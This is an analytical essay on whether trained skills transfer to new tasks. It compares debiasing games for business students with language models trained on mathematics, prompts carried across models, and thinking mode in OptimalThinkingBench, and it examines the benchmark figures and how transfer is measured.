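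Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training or tested far transfer. To count as far transfer, an improvement had to appear in a realistic situation, on a test unlike the training, without people knowing they were being measured. Only 12 studies qualified, and just one tested far transfer. Eleven of the 12 studied training with games or videos, and none followed people for longer than 12 weeks.

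### A racing team and a space shuttle

That study was *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). Business students at HEC Paris signed up to play the missing-neighbour game and, either before or after playing, worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

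In the case, a student leads a car-racing team and has to decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost, but an engine failure would also be expensive. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Neither graph is conclusive alone, but a student who compares them can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

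In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game chose to race, the wrong decision, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played it. The error rate was about 13 percentage points lower among trained students, but most of them still chose wrongly. The printed article gives the relative reduction as 29%, but the publisher's abstract now gives 19%, which matches the percentages above (13.4/72.2).

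The students chose their own sessions, so the more conscientious ones may have played earlier. The trained group scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (2.44 out of 3, compared with 2.18), though the training could have caused that. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores, grades and several other differences. They also separately analyzed the 50 students who had played within a day before or after the case, who should have been more alike. The gap was wider in this group, at 50.0% compared with 85.7%. This is the best evidence that the training caused the difference, but the group is small and the study was not preregistered.

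Evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had played 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had played at most 11 days before. Sellier and colleagues note that this difference could be due to chance. The nine-point difference between the long-delay students and the untrained students could also be due to chance, since only 57 students had the long delay.

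It is also unclear what the students learned. The trained group wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not reliably more arguments against it. They made no more use of temperature, the information that shows why racing is a mistake. The training may simply have made them more cautious, which happened to be right in this case. Sellier and colleagues tested for this by adjusting for how confident the students were in their decision, and the effect remained, but a person can be confident in a cautious decision. A better test would add a second version of the case in which the graphs favour racing.

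Korteling and colleagues suspect the students learned a "trick", a rule about looking for evidence against a hypothesis, but kept their broader tendency to favour what they already believed. They also call the transfer marginal, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students who showed it. I find the first objection less damaging than it sounds, because a rule that people apply to a new problem without a reminder is useful even if it doesn't change how they think in general.

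### Training models on mathematics

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Any resulting improvement in medicine, factual questions or everyday judgement would be far transfer. Researchers can test for this more cleanly in models than in people, because they can train copies of the same model in different ways.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, surveyed more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved at other things. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison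 with the same base model and with Google's Gemma 3. They also trained a copy of Qwen3 on mathematics and code together.

The table shows the results on three tests that involve little mathematics. HEAD-QA contains questions from medical exams. In HaluEval, a model must judge whether a text contains false information, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually takes.

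| Model and training | HEAD-QA | HaluEval | MC-TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues)** | | | |
| Before training | 37.6% | 35.7% | 67.7% |
| Reinforcement, mathematics | 40.2% | 40.7% | 74.0% |
| Imitation, mathematics | 34.8% | 2.3% | 38.2% |
| **Qwen3-14B (Cheng and colleagues)** | | | |
| Before training | 36.1% | 35.8% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement, mathematics | 37.0% | 29.1% | 63.5% |
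| Reinforcement, mathematics and code | 36.7% | 30.6% | 71.7% |
| Imitation, mathematics | 36.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| **Gemma-3-12B (Cheng and colleagues)** | | | |
| Before training | 39.2% | 61.2% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement, mathematics | 38.7% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Imitation, mathematics | 34.3% | 0.0% | 67.4% |

In Cheng's experiment, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3's score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 75.5% to 87.4%. The medical scores hardly changed. After training on the same problems, Qwen3 got better at everyday judgement and Gemma got worse. Adding code helped Qwen3 with everyday judgement but made little difference on the other two tests.

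The factual results contradict each other. With reinforcement learning, HaluEval scores rose by 5 points in one study and fell by almost 7 in the other, although both started from the same model. I would not rely much on either figure. A model that guesses at yes/no questions should get about half right, so a score of 36% suggests that Qwen3 often failed to give an answer the test could accept. The scores of zero after imitation almost certainly mean that the model stopped following the format, which is a real loss for a user but not evidence that it became worse at recognising false statements.

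Researchers also disagree about which kind of training transfers better. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports, as Huan and colleagues do, that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitation does, but it finds only limited gains outside mathematics. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), which leaves reinforcement learning for later work, only imitation of long worked solutions consistently helped with other reasoning tasks. That result fits part of Huan's. In Huan's study, imitation raised Qwen3's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 42.6% to 55.9%, and it hurt performance mainly on tests that need little reasoning.

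### Moving a prompt to another model

An instruction that works on one model may also fail on another. Most of the evidence comes from prompt optimisation, in which software rewrites a prompt many times and keeps the versions that raise a model's score. The resulting prompts describe how to do a particular task, so they are closer to specific strategies than to general instructions to be careful.

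In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles and then tested each prompt on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations of prompt and model, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but generally less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they made results worse.

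Other results show less transfer between models. On a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4%. Those models gave the same answer as before to about 90% of the questions. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for sorting the messages in a group chat into separate conversations. One set of prompts consistently helped Qwen3.5-9B but mostly did worse than the original prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

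Optimisation favours instructions that correct one model's mistakes, so it is not surprising that some of the benefit disappears when they are used with another model. "Think step by step" is not tailored to any one model, but in tests by Meincke and colleagues it also helped some models much more than others.

### Thinking on and off across 72 subjects

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on easy questions, where thinking should be unnecessary, and on hard problems, where it should help. The easy part has 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects, including history, law and veterinary medicine, and 133 simple mathematics problems. The table shows the change in Qwen3's accuracy on the general questions, in percentage points, when thinking mode was on.

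| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Multiple choice | Number | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +2.2 | +4.5 | +4.7 | +3.5 |
| 8 billion | +0.8 | +2.3 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 14 billion | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| 32 billion | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 235 billion | −1.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Thinking helped the smallest model and made little difference to the others. Aggarwal and colleagues found limited evidence that overthinking significantly harms accuracy, although it makes users wait. The Qwen3 models typically spent about 1,500 tokens on each easy question.

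Thinking before answering can still spoil individual answers. When asked which pop star is known for "Thank U, Next", one model mentioned Ariana Grande several times while thinking and then answered Lady Gaga. Aggarwal and colleagues compared 128 responses from each model before choosing such examples, so this one reflects more than a single unlucky run.

The test includes only questions that another model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered correctly eight times out of eight. Most of the facts in it are therefore very well known, which makes this kind of harm rare. The results can't rule out losses on facts that a model can only just recall, like those Wang and colleagues found with harder trivia questions.

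Models thought longer about science and engineering than about history, but the subjects they thought about longer did not reliably show higher accuracy or larger gains from thinking. Thinking length had a correlation of −0.46 with accuracy (p = .1) and 0.29 with improvement (p = .33). Judging by the p-values, Aggarwal and colleagues grouped the subjects into about 13 fields, which is too few for moderate correlations like these to be statistically significant.

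On the hard problems, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 14.0% to 52.4%. But Aggarwal and colleagues chose types of problem on which a small model with thinking had beaten a much larger one without it, so a large gain was to be expected. The problems were puzzles, algorithms, geometry, logic and competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether thinking helps with medical or factual questions.

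The benchmark also tested instructions. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to Qwen3 with thinking on made its reasoning about easy questions 7% to 11% longer in the three model sizes reported separately, but changed accuracy by less than a point. Telling the models not to overthink shortened their reasoning by 22% to 24%, again with almost no effect on accuracy. An instruction can therefore consistently change how long related models reason without making them more accurate.

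The effect of training a model to think less carried over only partly to questions outside mathematics. A method called AdaptThink cut one model's thinking by 82% across all the easy questions, but by only 37% on those outside mathematics.

### Failing to notice that a strategy applies

A person can use a strategy on a new task only after noticing that the task calls for it. Kahneman doubted in 2011 that debiasing training would work outside the laboratory, where nothing reminds people of bias. Morewedge and colleagues give several examples of expertise that doesn't carry over to other tasks. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, and doctors change their preference between two treatments when someone describes the same results as survival rates instead of death rates.

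Training people to recognise the same problem in different settings may help gains carry over. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Aczel and colleagues in which some people learned to spot analogies between situations that produce a bias, and others learned definitions and strategies. Four weeks later, only the analogy group had improved, and only on a combined score for four statistical biases. People often fail to notice that what they learned applies, but Sellier's students also seem to have used their training without a reminder.

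An instruction in the prompt reminds a model to reason carefully, but a model trained to reason still has to determine when long reasoning is worthwhile. People often fail to use a strategy where it would help, whereas the models in Aggarwal's test used long reasoning where it wasn't needed, apparently relying on superficial cues. Their reasoning was much longer when the answer was a number, even if it was a simple fact such as a date, and each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened it by about 42 tokens.

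### Missing knowledge and missing checks

Lack of knowledge limits transfer in both people and models. The residents in Mamede's experiments needed to know particular diseases as well as how to reflect, and a model learns no medicine from training on mathematics. The flat medical scores fit this explanation but are not a strong test of it. Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA by the probability the model gave to each option, without letting it write any reasoning, so the scores would have missed any improvement in how it reasoned in writing with its medical knowledge.

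A strategy may also fail on a new task because nothing in the task reveals a mistake. A doctor can't check a diagnosis as easily as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. The experiments on self-correction in models support this explanation, since revision worked much better when the model had an answer key or a search engine.

The evidence on people mostly concerns feedback during training. In their commentary, Swaryandini's co-authors say that students needed immediate feedback to improve, and that feedback on a career choice comes about 20 years too late. The advantage of games over videos fits that view. However, Korteling and colleagues describe experiments with another game, MACBETH, in which delayed feedback worked as well as immediate feedback. None of these experiments varied whether people could check their answers on the new task, as a direct test would.

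### A strategy that doesn't fit

Cheng and colleagues give a more precise account of why the same training can help with one task and harm another. They compared Qwen3's answers to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After training, 12.7% of the answers used strategies that had not appeared in the sample from before training.

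Their mathematical model treats each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Let S be the strategies that training favours for a new task, and M the strategies that actually work on it. If π₀ is the probability of choosing a strategy before training, then after idealised training

probability of a working strategy = π₀(S and M) / π₀(S).

Suppose a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training eliminates C without changing the ratio of A to B. The model will then choose A 62.5% of the time (50/80) and B 37.5%. Its chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 50% to 62.5% on a task where only A works, but falls from 20% to zero on a task where only C works, even though it has learned nothing false.

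The theory also suggests why imitation can do more damage than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, while imitation favours only the strategies in the worked solutions. Those solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which would explain why Gemma lost more than Qwen3. The argument is based on a much simpler system than a real language model, and Cheng and colleagues used another model to classify the strategies. Their results fit the theory but don't prove that a change of strategy caused the gains and losses.

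Strategies can fail in people for similar reasons. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, looking for a general pattern slowed people down when the examples had exceptions. However, only the work on models measures how training changes the choice of strategy.

### Gains that belong to the test

Sometimes there may be little improvement to transfer, because part of the original gain came from the test itself. People can become used to a type of question, which may explain why they improved even after an unrelated video. Morewedge's players also improved on problems they had not practised, which suggests that familiarity with the taught problems does not fully explain the gain, but the unpractised problems came from the same set of questionnaires.

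In models, the way researchers measure transfer can make it look much larger than it is. Huan and colleagues summarise it with an index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

The reported index for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks is 79.6, which seems to mean that most of the gain carried over. But about 87% of the total relative gain on those tasks came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Scores on the other three tests rose by 35%, 37% and 7% in relative terms.

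When Cheng and colleagues gave the same test to the same base model, it scored 54.3% before any training. With that starting score, Huan's index would be only about 14. The base model's MC-TACO score also differed by 17.7 points between the two studies, more than reinforcement learning on mathematics added in either. Researchers would need to show that the untrained model could already understand the question and answer in the required form before crediting such training with better judgement in another field.
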